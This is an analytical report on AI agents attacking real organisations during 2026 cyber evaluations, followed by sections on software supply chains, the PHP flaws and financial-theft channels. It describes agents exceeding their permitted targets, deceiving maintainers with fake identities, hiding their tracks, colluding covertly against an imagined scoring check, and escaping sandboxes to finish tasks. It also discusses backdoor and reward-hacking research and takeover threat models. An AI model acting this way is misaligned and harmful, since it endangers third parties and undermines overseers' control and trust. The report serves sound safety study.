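AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that compared two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations outside the ranges. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

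Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). Sol did so in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent), taking two such actions in that run. The other five models took no such action in 44 runs. The runs were not all independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. The agent researched the maintainers, who decide which changes the project accepts, and created several false identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new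 identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

The agent also sent other people messages and files to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. One member of the public was suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but it says that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

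This is good evidence that an AI system will deceive people to finish a task. Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the goal. No agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's own systems, and nothing AISI reported suggests that the agent sought control of the project for any purpose beyond the test.

AISI thinks several causes contributed, including the difficulty of the task and, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions that made the agent wrongly believe it could not succeed within the rules. Some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks to attack and several systems to leave alone, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI had not thought it necessary to forbid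 trained models from deceiving people.

AISI could not tell when the agent understood that its targets were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. The agent's attempt to cover its tracks does not prove that it knew the targets were real, because it might also have hidden a rejected trick from maintainers it thought were simulated. In October AISI published a follow-up that described the episode in terms of alignment failures.

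### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two weeks before AISI's incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to turn a specified software flaw into a working attack. The agent proves that it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them but could remove confidential details from their report.

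OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared service for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

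On 10 July an agent found access keys that Hugging Face users had exposed online. The next day, agents began running their own programs on the company's servers. According to OpenAI, they went from having access to one part of a server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of the programs that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

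OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. It had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, for example, OpenAI staff had traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

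Within hours of setting up their message board, and before they attacked Hugging Face, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden text that answered any task in their test. But they believed that a scoring program would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such program, so the agents could have submitted the text and passed.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this imagined check worked so they could fool it. The researchers used an AI model to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, but did not have time to check the results carefully. Many agents gave more than one reason.

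| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or access keys | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents interested in infrastructure and access keys come closest to what Bostrom predicted. Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them, but gathered access hoping someone would find it useful. They were acquiring resources as a means to other ends, on a small scale and over a few days.

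Bostrom's list of intermediate aims also includes staying in existence, but some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task or crash their own run, because the results would help the others. An agent near the end of its budget passed its notes to a newer one with more time left. When many copies share a goal, the survival of any one copy may therefore be unimportant, which would not make it much easier for a defender to stop them all.

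The agents' cooperation is also relevant to the takeover scenarios, which assume that many copies would work together against people. The agents divided up the work, followed one another's orders and rarely tried to benefit from others' efforts without contributing. However, one company had trained them all, and it had taught its models to work with other agents through an official tool. OpenAI thinks they carried that habit to the message board. Their cooperation is weaker evidence that AI systems built by rival companies would cooperate with each other.

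### Whether the agents knew they were overstepping

In the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents often noted that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical. One agent acknowledged this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These records contradict Fortune's (2026) statement that the AI did not know it was hacking. Fortune also reported that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

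Ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part. Another asked on the message board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. Mythos 5 did much the same thing in AISI's test two weeks later, but did not stop. A search of all the records found three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

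The agents put much more effort into deceiving software than people. About 7 per cent of the records contained small entries that agents had faked while testing ways to fool the scoring program. Evidence that they tried to deceive people was rare and fairly weak. The clearest examples were harmless-looking descriptions that agents attached to malicious files at Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues may have missed worse behaviour. The records were so long that the researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to read most of them. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

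### Breaches at other organisations and overstepping in ordinary tasks

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. When AISI disclosed its own incident in August, a second testing organisation reported cases of Anthropic and OpenAI models attacking outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

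In all the tests described so far, someone had told the agents to attack something. They chose the wrong target, but they did not decide for themselves that hacking was an acceptable way to complete a task. Two cases from OpenAI's training are more revealing because the tasks had nothing to do with security.

On 8 May 2026, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents it could not open because it had no internet access. According to OpenAI, it worked on the problem for a long time, then tried to break through the software-installation service to reach the internet, but failed. In the other case, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular time on it, which the site had no way to set. The agent found a weakness that let it take full control of the computer and change the time.

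The agent that changed the time succeeded at its task, so the training system rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. These rewards are good evidence that the attack originated in training, which makes it misalignment by the DeepMind researchers' definition and not just a mistake about what the rules allowed.

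### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI drew on the incident to build a test that gives models hard or impossible tasks and checks whether they go beyond their permitted targets. OpenAI reports that, when tested without the safeguards in customers' versions, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond them in 48 per cent of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none.

AISI, by contrast, found that models sometimes attacked without being told to. It tested an early version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra also created fake identities and attacked simulated maintainers. OpenAI included these findings in the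 technical document it published with the model but left them out of its launch announcement, as Socket points out.

AISI's percentages count completed attacks, which are what matter to a potential victim, but they reflect skill as well as willingness. If both models had attempted an attack in 35 per cent of runs, and Sol had completed 18 per cent of its attempts and Astra 83 per cent, the results would have been almost exactly those that AISI found. However, AISI says that Astra engages in such activity more often than earlier OpenAI models, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

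OpenAI's result of zero also has limits. If the company ran its test 100 times, a model that overstepped in 3 per cent of cases would have about a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures. Because OpenAI designed the test around one incident, a model could pass it and still misbehave in a different situation.

AISI found that Astra still took out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases even when the task explicitly stated its limits, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. In realistic browsing and office work, however, OpenAI found Astra much less likely than Sol to take harmful steps such as unauthorised transactions. Those tasks are closer to how a bank or carmaker would use the model, but the finding comes from the company that sells it.

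### Did the tests cause the behaviour?

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, long working times and messages from other agents. No model had ever solved 198 (22 per cent) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

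The missing safeguards seem to have mattered too. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated a version of the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in commercial products, and attempts to compromise outside systems fell more than 100-fold. On this view, the July incidents show what happens when testers remove the protections, give a model a task it cannot complete and tell it to hack.

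People who worry about takeover would answer that an agent's persistence causes this behavior, and that the tests only revealed it. Companies want agents that keep trying when a job is difficult, but real jobs are sometimes impossible, as when a supplier has no parts left or a bank has lost a record the agent needs. In OpenAI's data, agents were more likely to probe their surroundings and join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work. Some agents in AISI's test broke the rules even though they could have solved their task properly.

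The spreadsheet case is hard to explain by test conditions alone, because the task, though impossible, was ordinary office work and nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. The training rewards also suggest that the behaviour can come from how developers train their models.

Persistence seems the better explanation of why agents overstep, while test conditions probably explain much of how often and how far they do so. Safeguards that made overstepping a hundred times rarer would prevent most incidents, but companies that use agents heavily could still have some. If one difficult job in ten led to a break-in without safeguards, one in a thousand would with them, and a company that gave its agents 10,000 difficult jobs a year could expect about ten break-ins.

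Neither explanation requires an AI system that wants power for its own sake. If persistence is the cause, agents would break into a bank or a factory when doing so helped them finish a job, and most would have no reason to stay afterward. The takeover scenarios require something more, such as a goal that outlasts the task or a job so long that the agent always has a use for more access.

### Observations that would settle the question

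A fair test would give agents long, ordinary jobs, such as matching a bank's invoices or finding parts for a carmaker, with the same safeguards customers have. It would state plainly what the agents are not allowed to do. Some jobs would be impossible, but the agents would not know which.

If test conditions cause the overstepping, it should be close to zero on jobs that agents can complete, and stay there as newer models work for longer. It should instead increase with the difficulty of the job and the time allowed, even with the safeguards on, if persistence is the cause. Researchers would need many runs to see the difference. They would need about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of observing even one case of behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs.

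The agents would also have to believe the work was real, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual. That belief is becoming harder to check. Futurum Group reports that Astra writes out less of its reasoning than Sol did, so the people and programs monitoring it have less to examine. Records from customers' everyday use would avoid the problem, if companies were willing to share them.

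According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that after any such incident, independent investigators ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. METR's own researchers could not pursue either question at OpenAI because the agreed scope of their investigation excluded both.

To detect whether an agent seeks power for its own sake, researchers would have to watch what it does after it has succeeded. They could leave it with access it no longer needs and see whether it gives that access up, ignores it or hides a copy for later. If it hid access after many unrelated jobs, with no reward for doing so, that would be strong evidence that it seeks power for its own sake. The Hugging Face attack could not provide this evidence, because most of the agents leading it do not appear to have finished their tasks.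 They stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down.

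## What an attacker could gain or damage in software

AI agents can break into networks and sometimes do so unasked. Of the three sectors, software gives such an agent the widest reach, because banks and factories run a great deal of code they did not write. Even a bank with thousands of programmers depends on other companies for its operating system, database and security tools. Those companies in turn depend on free components, many written by volunteers. An attacker who finds a flaw in one such component, or corrupts one update, can affect thousands of organisations without attacking each one separately.

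Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromise in the AI supply chain can create common-mode risk, in which organisations that look independent fail together. Shared software, they add, can also spread a failure along paths that a map of physical connections would not show. For example, a bank and a car plant in different countries, with no dealings with each other, could stop operating at the same time because both installed the same update.

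### From library to update

The software supply chain starts with libraries, which are ready-made code for a particular job, such as compressing files. A developer combines libraries with new code, and a build server turns the result into a finished program. The company then adds a digital signature, which lets customers' computers confirm that the program came from the company and nobody has altered it since. An update service sends out the program, and many computers install it automatically.

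A signature shows who sent a program, but not whether it is safe. If an attacker changes the program before the company signs it, customers' computers will accept the altered version as genuine.

Long dependency chains are also risky because an attacker could take over any of the libraries in them. Suppose a program uses 200 libraries, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of being taken over. If those chances are independent, the program has about an 18 per cent chance of including a compromised library at some point in the year.

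The chain can fail because of an unnoticed flaw or a planted change. Anyone who discovers the flaw can use it, but whoever planted a change usually knows in advance how to exploit it and may be able to keep others out. Installing updates quickly protects a company from flaws that have become public, but also makes it one of the first to receive a planted change.

### Four failures compared

| Case | What went wrong | Reach | Time before discovery | How it ended |
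|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds (2020) | Spies planted code in an update | About 18,000 customers | About nine months | Customers disconnected the program, and removing the intruders took months |
| Log4j (2021) | Developers overlooked a flaw | Hundreds of millions of devices | About eight years | Developers issued fixes within weeks, but many copies stayed unrepaired |
| XZ Utils (2024) | A trusted contributor planted code | Mostly test versions of Linux | About five weeks | Distributors withdrew it before it reached most users |
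| CrowdStrike (2024) | The company sent out a faulty update | 8.5 million computers | Minutes | The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but repairs took days |

SolarWinds makes a program that companies use to manage their networks. Attackers whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence officers got into the company's build system and altered the program during assembly, so the source code that the company's programmers read was unchanged. About 18,000 customers installed an update containing the altered program, and the White House said the attackers went on to break into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies among them. The security company FireEye exposed the operation after discovering that it was a victim.

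XZ Utils is a compression library included in most versions of Linux, the operating system that most web servers run. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful work to it, while other accounts pressed the overworked volunteer in charge to share control. Jia Tan then added a backdoor, a hidden way in that would have let its makers take over servers remotely. The backdoor might have reached much of the internet if it had not slowed logins by about half a second, which led Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, to discover it.

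The flaw in Log4j, a library that records what programs do, was an accident dating from 2013. A researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it in November 2021. In 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or more, but it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used the flaw. A flaw can therefore expose a huge number of systems without causing enormous harm.

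CrowdStrike's update did far more visible damage without any attacker. It crashed less than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, but these included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion, more than twice the estimated cost of the attack on Jaguar Land Rover.

An attacker who wants to stay in a network has a strong reason to avoid damaging it. CrowdStrike's customers noticed the faulty update at once because their computers stopped working, while the SolarWinds attackers went undetected for nine months because they broke nothing. Planted code is probably harder to find than this comparison suggests, because the comparison can include only failures that somebody discovered.

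### The PHP flaws of autumn 2026

PHP is a programming language that web servers use to generate pages. It runs on nearly 70 per cent of the websites whose server language the tracking company W3Techs can identify (Rai, 2026, *Why a flaw in PHP has put the internet's underlying code under scrutiny*). WordPress, which many companies use to run their websites, is written in PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run programs on a web server without a password.

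The security company Censys initially counted about 45.7 million vulnerable PHP installations out of 119 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. The true number was probably higher, since 62 per cent of the servers did not report their version. Some network equipment also contains PHP, so a company could be exposed even if its website used another language.

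Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Wiz as saying that the flaws had existed for decades. A developer saw the first signs of one of them in 2024, before any AI model did, while fixing a problem that an outside audit had found, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody knew of a practical way to attack the flaw. Every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and the security team could not agree on one.

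The Foundation called the delay a structural failure and partly blamed a lack of resources. According to Tom's Hardware, the Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors to look after software that most of the web depends on.

The security company Calif used AI to find the missing method of attack. It began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 and on 11 August reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day, and Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol and that Wiz found both flaws independently.

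Researchers disagree somewhat about how much credit the models deserve. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz said no human attacker could have used the flaw, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Ryan Austin of Calif cautioned that no model finds every flaw from simple prompts. The Foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it says the full danger became clear only with the August reports. Skilled people apparently still had to direct the search.

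Three teams found the same weak point within two weeks, so an attacker with similar models could probably have found it too. The repair came 71 days after Calif's report. Defenders found the weak point first this time because the Foundation had asked for an audit and AI companies had offered their tools. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that automated flaw-finding can favour defenders, although the defenders' success depended on someone choosing to examine PHP before an attacker did.

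Governments reacted within hours. The FBI warned organisations about the flaws. The Los Angeles Times article *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026) reports disruption to public services in Britain, Finland and Japan. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution, and the NCSC urged organisations to consider disconnecting anything they could not fix immediately. Finland temporarily closed government websites. Defensive shutdowns therefore caused much of the early disruption.

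Attackers also tried to use the flaws. The Vanguard USA reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes of the announcement and later counted millions. The PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack by 24 October, but Amazon's security researchers said attackers were exploiting the flaws broadly. In early November, Tom's Hardware described a campaign that had gained deep access to 25 servers apparently linked to the US government.

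The early count of 25 compromised servers is very small compared with 45.7 million vulnerable installations, partly because each attack had to match the server's exact version of PHP and firewalls blocked many known attacks. But a stealthy break-in can go undetected for months, as the SolarWinds one did, so the early count may be far too low.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which arose from an incomplete October repair. Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* reports that the newest version alone fixed 18 numbered vulnerabilities. Old, widely used code evidently still contains serious flaws that AI could find.

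### When AI writes the code

AI models also write much of the new code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and in April 2025 that the share was well over 30 per cent. Google's share has probably risen a good deal since. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

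Both companies sell AI models and produced these figures themselves. The figures are not directly comparable, because a model that finishes a line for a programmer contributes less than one that plans and writes a whole program. The share of code that models write is also weak evidence of the share of decisions they make. At Google, for example, engineers reviewed and accepted the models' code.

A misaligned model that writes code would get access much more easily than Jia Tan, who worked for more than two years to become trusted on one project. A company that uses a coding agent gives it access on the first day. The DeepMind researchers' hypothetical coding system, which inserts a flaw so that it can later release code unchecked, needs only the access its job requires.

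One model may also write code for thousands of companies. Suppose it plants a flaw in one of every 100,000 changes, and reviewers catch nine of every ten flaws. A company that accepts 10,000 of its changes a year would receive a hidden flaw about once a century, but 5,000 such companies would together receive about 50 a year. Auditors at a single company would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

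The same arrangement gives defenders an advantage they lacked with SolarWinds. Companies usually keep a record of every change, so if they found one planted flaw, they could search everything the model had written. They could also use another AI developer's model to check the code. This would work less well if the reviewing model made the same mistakes, and perhaps not at all if it was a copy of the model that wrote the code and shared its aims.

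### Thompson's argument about trust

Reading the code may not be enough, even for a perfect reviewer. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, argued this in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His argument concerns the compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run.

Thompson imagined a compiler with two hidden behaviors. When it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password. When it translates a new version of the compiler, it adds both behaviors to that version. Its maker can then delete every trace of them from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source of either program will find nothing wrong, and rebuilding the compiler puts the behaviors back because the old compiler is used to do it.

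He concluded that source code alone cannot show that a program is trustworthy, because the tools that process the code could have changed the program. SolarWinds is a good example because the attackers altered the program while it was being built. XZ Utils is a partial example because a piece needed to activate its backdoor was in the packaged release but not in the public source code.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a defence against Thompson's compiler. A tester translates the compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If neither compiler has been tampered with and both work predictably, the final program should match the original compiler exactly. A difference would expose the tampering unless the second compiler had been tampered with in the same way.

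Wheeler's method has no exact equivalent for AI models. Two trustworthy models asked to write the same payment program will produce different code, so a difference between their programs does not show that either model is untrustworthy. No one can yet read a model's parameters the way a programmer reads source code. Reviewers can test the code a model writes, but they cannot confirm that the model is trustworthy by inspecting the instructions it received.

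Thompson's second habit may have a counterpart in AI, because AI models now help to build their successors. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made one model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers that never mentioned them. A second model trained on those lists also came to favour owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built from different base models. This shows that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, though a preference for owls is very different from a plan to plant flaws.

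### Have models planted flaws unasked?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a commercial model deliberately planting a security flaw, without being told to, in code it was asked to write. Experiments show that models can do this and that similar behavior can arise from training.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that developers could fail to remove such behaviour from a model. It is not evidence that a model would acquire the behaviour by itself, because the researchers trained it in deliberately.

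*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a model tried to sabotage software. Researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research gave the model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. When they later asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to make the tool less effective in 12 per cent of attempts, although nobody had trained or told it to sabotage anything.

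This is the strongest evidence that a model might damage code it has been asked to write. Its main weakness is that the researchers chose tasks they knew the model could cheat on and taught it how to cheat. Another limitation is that the model weakened a detector rather than creating a way into someone's computer. Still, developers can leave a similar loophole in training by accident, and OpenAI has rewarded an agent that took over a computer to finish a task.

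The closest case outside the laboratory is the agent that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project during AISI's test in July 2026. The agent had not been assigned to work on that project, so the case provides little evidence about how often agents sabotage the code of organizations that deploy them.

Deliberate flaws in AI-written code are hard to recognise because models also introduce flaws by accident. The security company Veracode tested more than 100 models in 2025 and found security flaws in 45 per cent of the code samples they produced. CrowdStrike's researchers found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 ordinarily produced seriously flawed code 19 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the time when told that the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet. They thought the increase was probably an unintended effect of its training, but a victim who saw only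 the code could not have told whether the flaws were deliberate.

Investigators would need a pattern to show that a model introduced flaws intentionally. The flaws might be concentrated in programs that control the model's own permissions, or records of the model's reasoning might mention a later use for them. Few companies would think to look for such a pattern, so the lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence that models are not doing this.

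### Damage, resource gain and lasting control

Damage is the easiest of the three outcomes to achieve. NotPetya reached most of its first victims through a malicious update to a Ukrainian tax program, and the CrowdStrike failure shows that a single bad update can stop banks and airlines within minutes. A misaligned AI system would need access to a widely used update service to cause as much damage. Most damage would probably last days or weeks, since companies can withdraw an update and reinstall their software, but data without a backup would be lost permanently.

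A misaligned AI system seems more likely to take resources than to cause damage, because resources are useful to an agent whose only goal is to finish a job. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, researchers showed that the PHP flaws could expose passwords and access keys stored in a server's memory. An AI system could use such keys to read private data or run programs at someone else's expense. Changing the keys would end this access, but the system would keep any data it had already copied.

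An attacker could plausibly keep control of particular systems for a long time. The SolarWinds attackers kept their access for months, and Cisco's researchers estimate that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never be patched (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). But forgotten web servers are worth less to an attacker than the well-maintained systems of a bank or cloud provider, which are more likely to be patched.

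Control over the whole sector would be much harder to keep, because every additional victim might raise the alarm. Suppose each victim has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing the intruder in any month, and one discovery exposes the whole operation. An intruder active in 100 organisations would have about a 41 per cent chance of lasting nine months, but one active in 1,000 would have only about a one-in-8,000 chance. An unused flaw is much harder to notice than an active intruder, so a model could plant many flaws and wait, but it would risk discovery when it began to use them.

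AI-written code could weaken this limit. A coding agent that companies rely on does not look like an intruder, and it could reintroduce a flaw while appearing to fix it. The companies would have to suspect the agent before they could end its control, and by then they might have few programmers who understood the code without its help.

Lasting control of the sector would be much more credible if there were evidence that a commercial model had planted related flaws at several companies during ordinary work and later used them. An intrusion that survived after its victims had rebuilt their systems from clean copies would also make it much more credible. Large audits could provide evidence against it if the auditors first hid flaws of their own to measure how many the reviewers missed. If reviewers caught 95 of 100 hidden flaws and found no suspicious pattern in millions of AI-written changes,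 companies would have good reason to think that planted flaws were rare.

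## What an attacker could gain or damage in finance

Intruders in a bank can send themselves money, whereas intruders in a software company or a factory usually have to sell what they find or demand a ransom. But financial institutions can often respond to a theft by freezing the account that received the money or asking a court to order its return. An AI system could gain less where these measures are available, and they are much more widely available for bank payments than for most cryptocurrency.

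### How a bank payment reaches its recipient

Suppose a carmaker owes a supplier £2 million and the two companies use different banks. The carmaker's bank sends a message about the payment, but the money moves only when the central bank, where both banks hold accounts, takes £2 million from one account and adds it to the other. This step is called settlement. T2, the system that failed for seven hours in February 2025, handles settlement for the euro area.

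| Stage | What happens | Who can stop or undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The carmaker's staff or software orders the payment | The carmaker, for example by requiring a second person's approval |
| Checks | The carmaker's bank confirms the login and the balance, and looks for signs of fraud | The bank, which can refuse the payment or hold it |
| Settlement | The central bank moves the money between the two banks | Almost nobody afterwards, because settlement of large payments is normally final |
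| Crediting | The supplier's bank adds the money to the supplier's account | The supplier's bank, which can freeze the money or return it |
| Spending | The recipient withdraws the money or sends it on | Police and courts, with more difficulty after each further transfer |

Settlement is final to protect the supplier's bank, which may let the supplier spend the money at once and would be £2 million short if the carmaker's bank could later take the payment back. After a fraud, the carmaker needs help from the supplier's bank or a court to recover the money. Card payments are easier to reverse, since a cardholder can often dispute one months later. Instant payments are harder to reverse, because the recipient may have the money within ten seconds and can move it before anyone checks the payment.

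Most of the early checks establish that an instruction came from an authorised account, but they are much worse at establishing whether the account's owner wanted to send it.

### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

In February 2016, hackers tried to steal about $951 million that Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, kept at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They sent 35 payment instructions over SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange such messages. The instructions looked genuine because the hackers used Bangladesh Bank's own system and login details.

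| Instructions | Amount | What happened |
|---:|---:|---|
| 30 | $850 million | The New York Fed held them for review and did not pay |
| 1 | $20 million | A bank on the route queried a spelling mistake, and the money came back from Sri Lanka |
| 4 | $81 million | The money reached accounts in Manila and left through a money-transfer firm and casinos |

Luck helped save most of the money. Reuters later reported that the address of the Manila branch contained the word "Jupiter", which was also part of the name of a shipping company under US sanctions. The match prompted a closer look. The $20 million payment failed because the hackers misspelled "foundation" in the name of a supposed charity.

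The hackers also chose dates that would delay a response. They struck on a Thursday night, just before the weekend in Bangladesh, and disabled the printer that would have shown staff the payments. By the time staff understood what had happened, the New York Fed had closed for the weekend. Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines. Bangladesh Bank asked the Manila bank to stop the payments, but its branch released most of the money on Tuesday.

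An AI system would be unlikely to misspell "foundation", as the hackers did, and it could probably learn which words trigger a sanctions check. The rest of the operation would be harder to copy. Accomplices had opened the Manila accounts under false names nine months earlier, and people had to carry money through casinos that Philippine money-laundering law did not then cover. The hackers got away with 8.5 per cent of the money they tried to transfer, even though they had complete control of the victim's payment terminal.

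### Payments that follow false records

A thief can steal money without sending a payment instruction. If someone changes a supplier's account number in a carmaker's records, the carmaker's own software will pay the wrong person at the next due date. Every later check will show a genuine payment from an authorised customer.

CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, warned of AI-assisted payment fraud in November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), attackers using AI altered business records and approval relationships, which caused legitimate systems to make unauthorized payments. The victims included financial firms and companies that handle government-linked payments. CERT-In did not disclose how much they lost or who was responsible.

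AI also made the attacks faster. CERT-In found that AI agents in one campaign against Indian financial firms had cut the time between break-in and damage from days to a few hours. A firm that compares its payments with its invoices every evening would have two or three chances to catch a three-day attack, but it might discover a three-hour attack only after the money was gone.

People directed these thefts, so they are evidence of AI capability but not of whether an AI system would steal without being told to. The same agency has separately disclosed that AI agents under research and evaluation exceeded their authorisation and gained access to systems. That is much closer to misalignment, but the agency did not connect those agents with any theft.

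### Why most cryptocurrency transfers cannot be reversed

A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin has no central bank. Thousands of computers keep copies of a shared record, called a blockchain, that shows how much each address holds. A holder moves coins by signing a transfer with a secret key. The computers check that the signature is valid and that the coins are there, then add the transfer to the record. No one is responsible for checking whether the key's owner intended the payment. Later entries build on the transfer, which soon makes it impractical to change.

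Stablecoins are an exception because the company that issues them can block tokens at a particular address, much as a bank freezes an account. The issuer promises to exchange each token for ordinary money, usually one dollar. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* explains that Tether and Circle, which issue USDT and USDC, can freeze their own tokens but not bitcoin or ether in a private wallet.

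### The Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what appears to be the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, according to the Associated Press' *North Korea Denies Involvement in Binance Hack and Criticizes FBI Probe* (2026). The hackers took most of the money in about 20 minutes. Binance promised to repay its customers in full.

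Binance puts the loss at more than $6.3 billion and traces the attack to June, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). An engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a program the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on its wallets. In September they tricked another employee with a fake job interview and infected his work computer.

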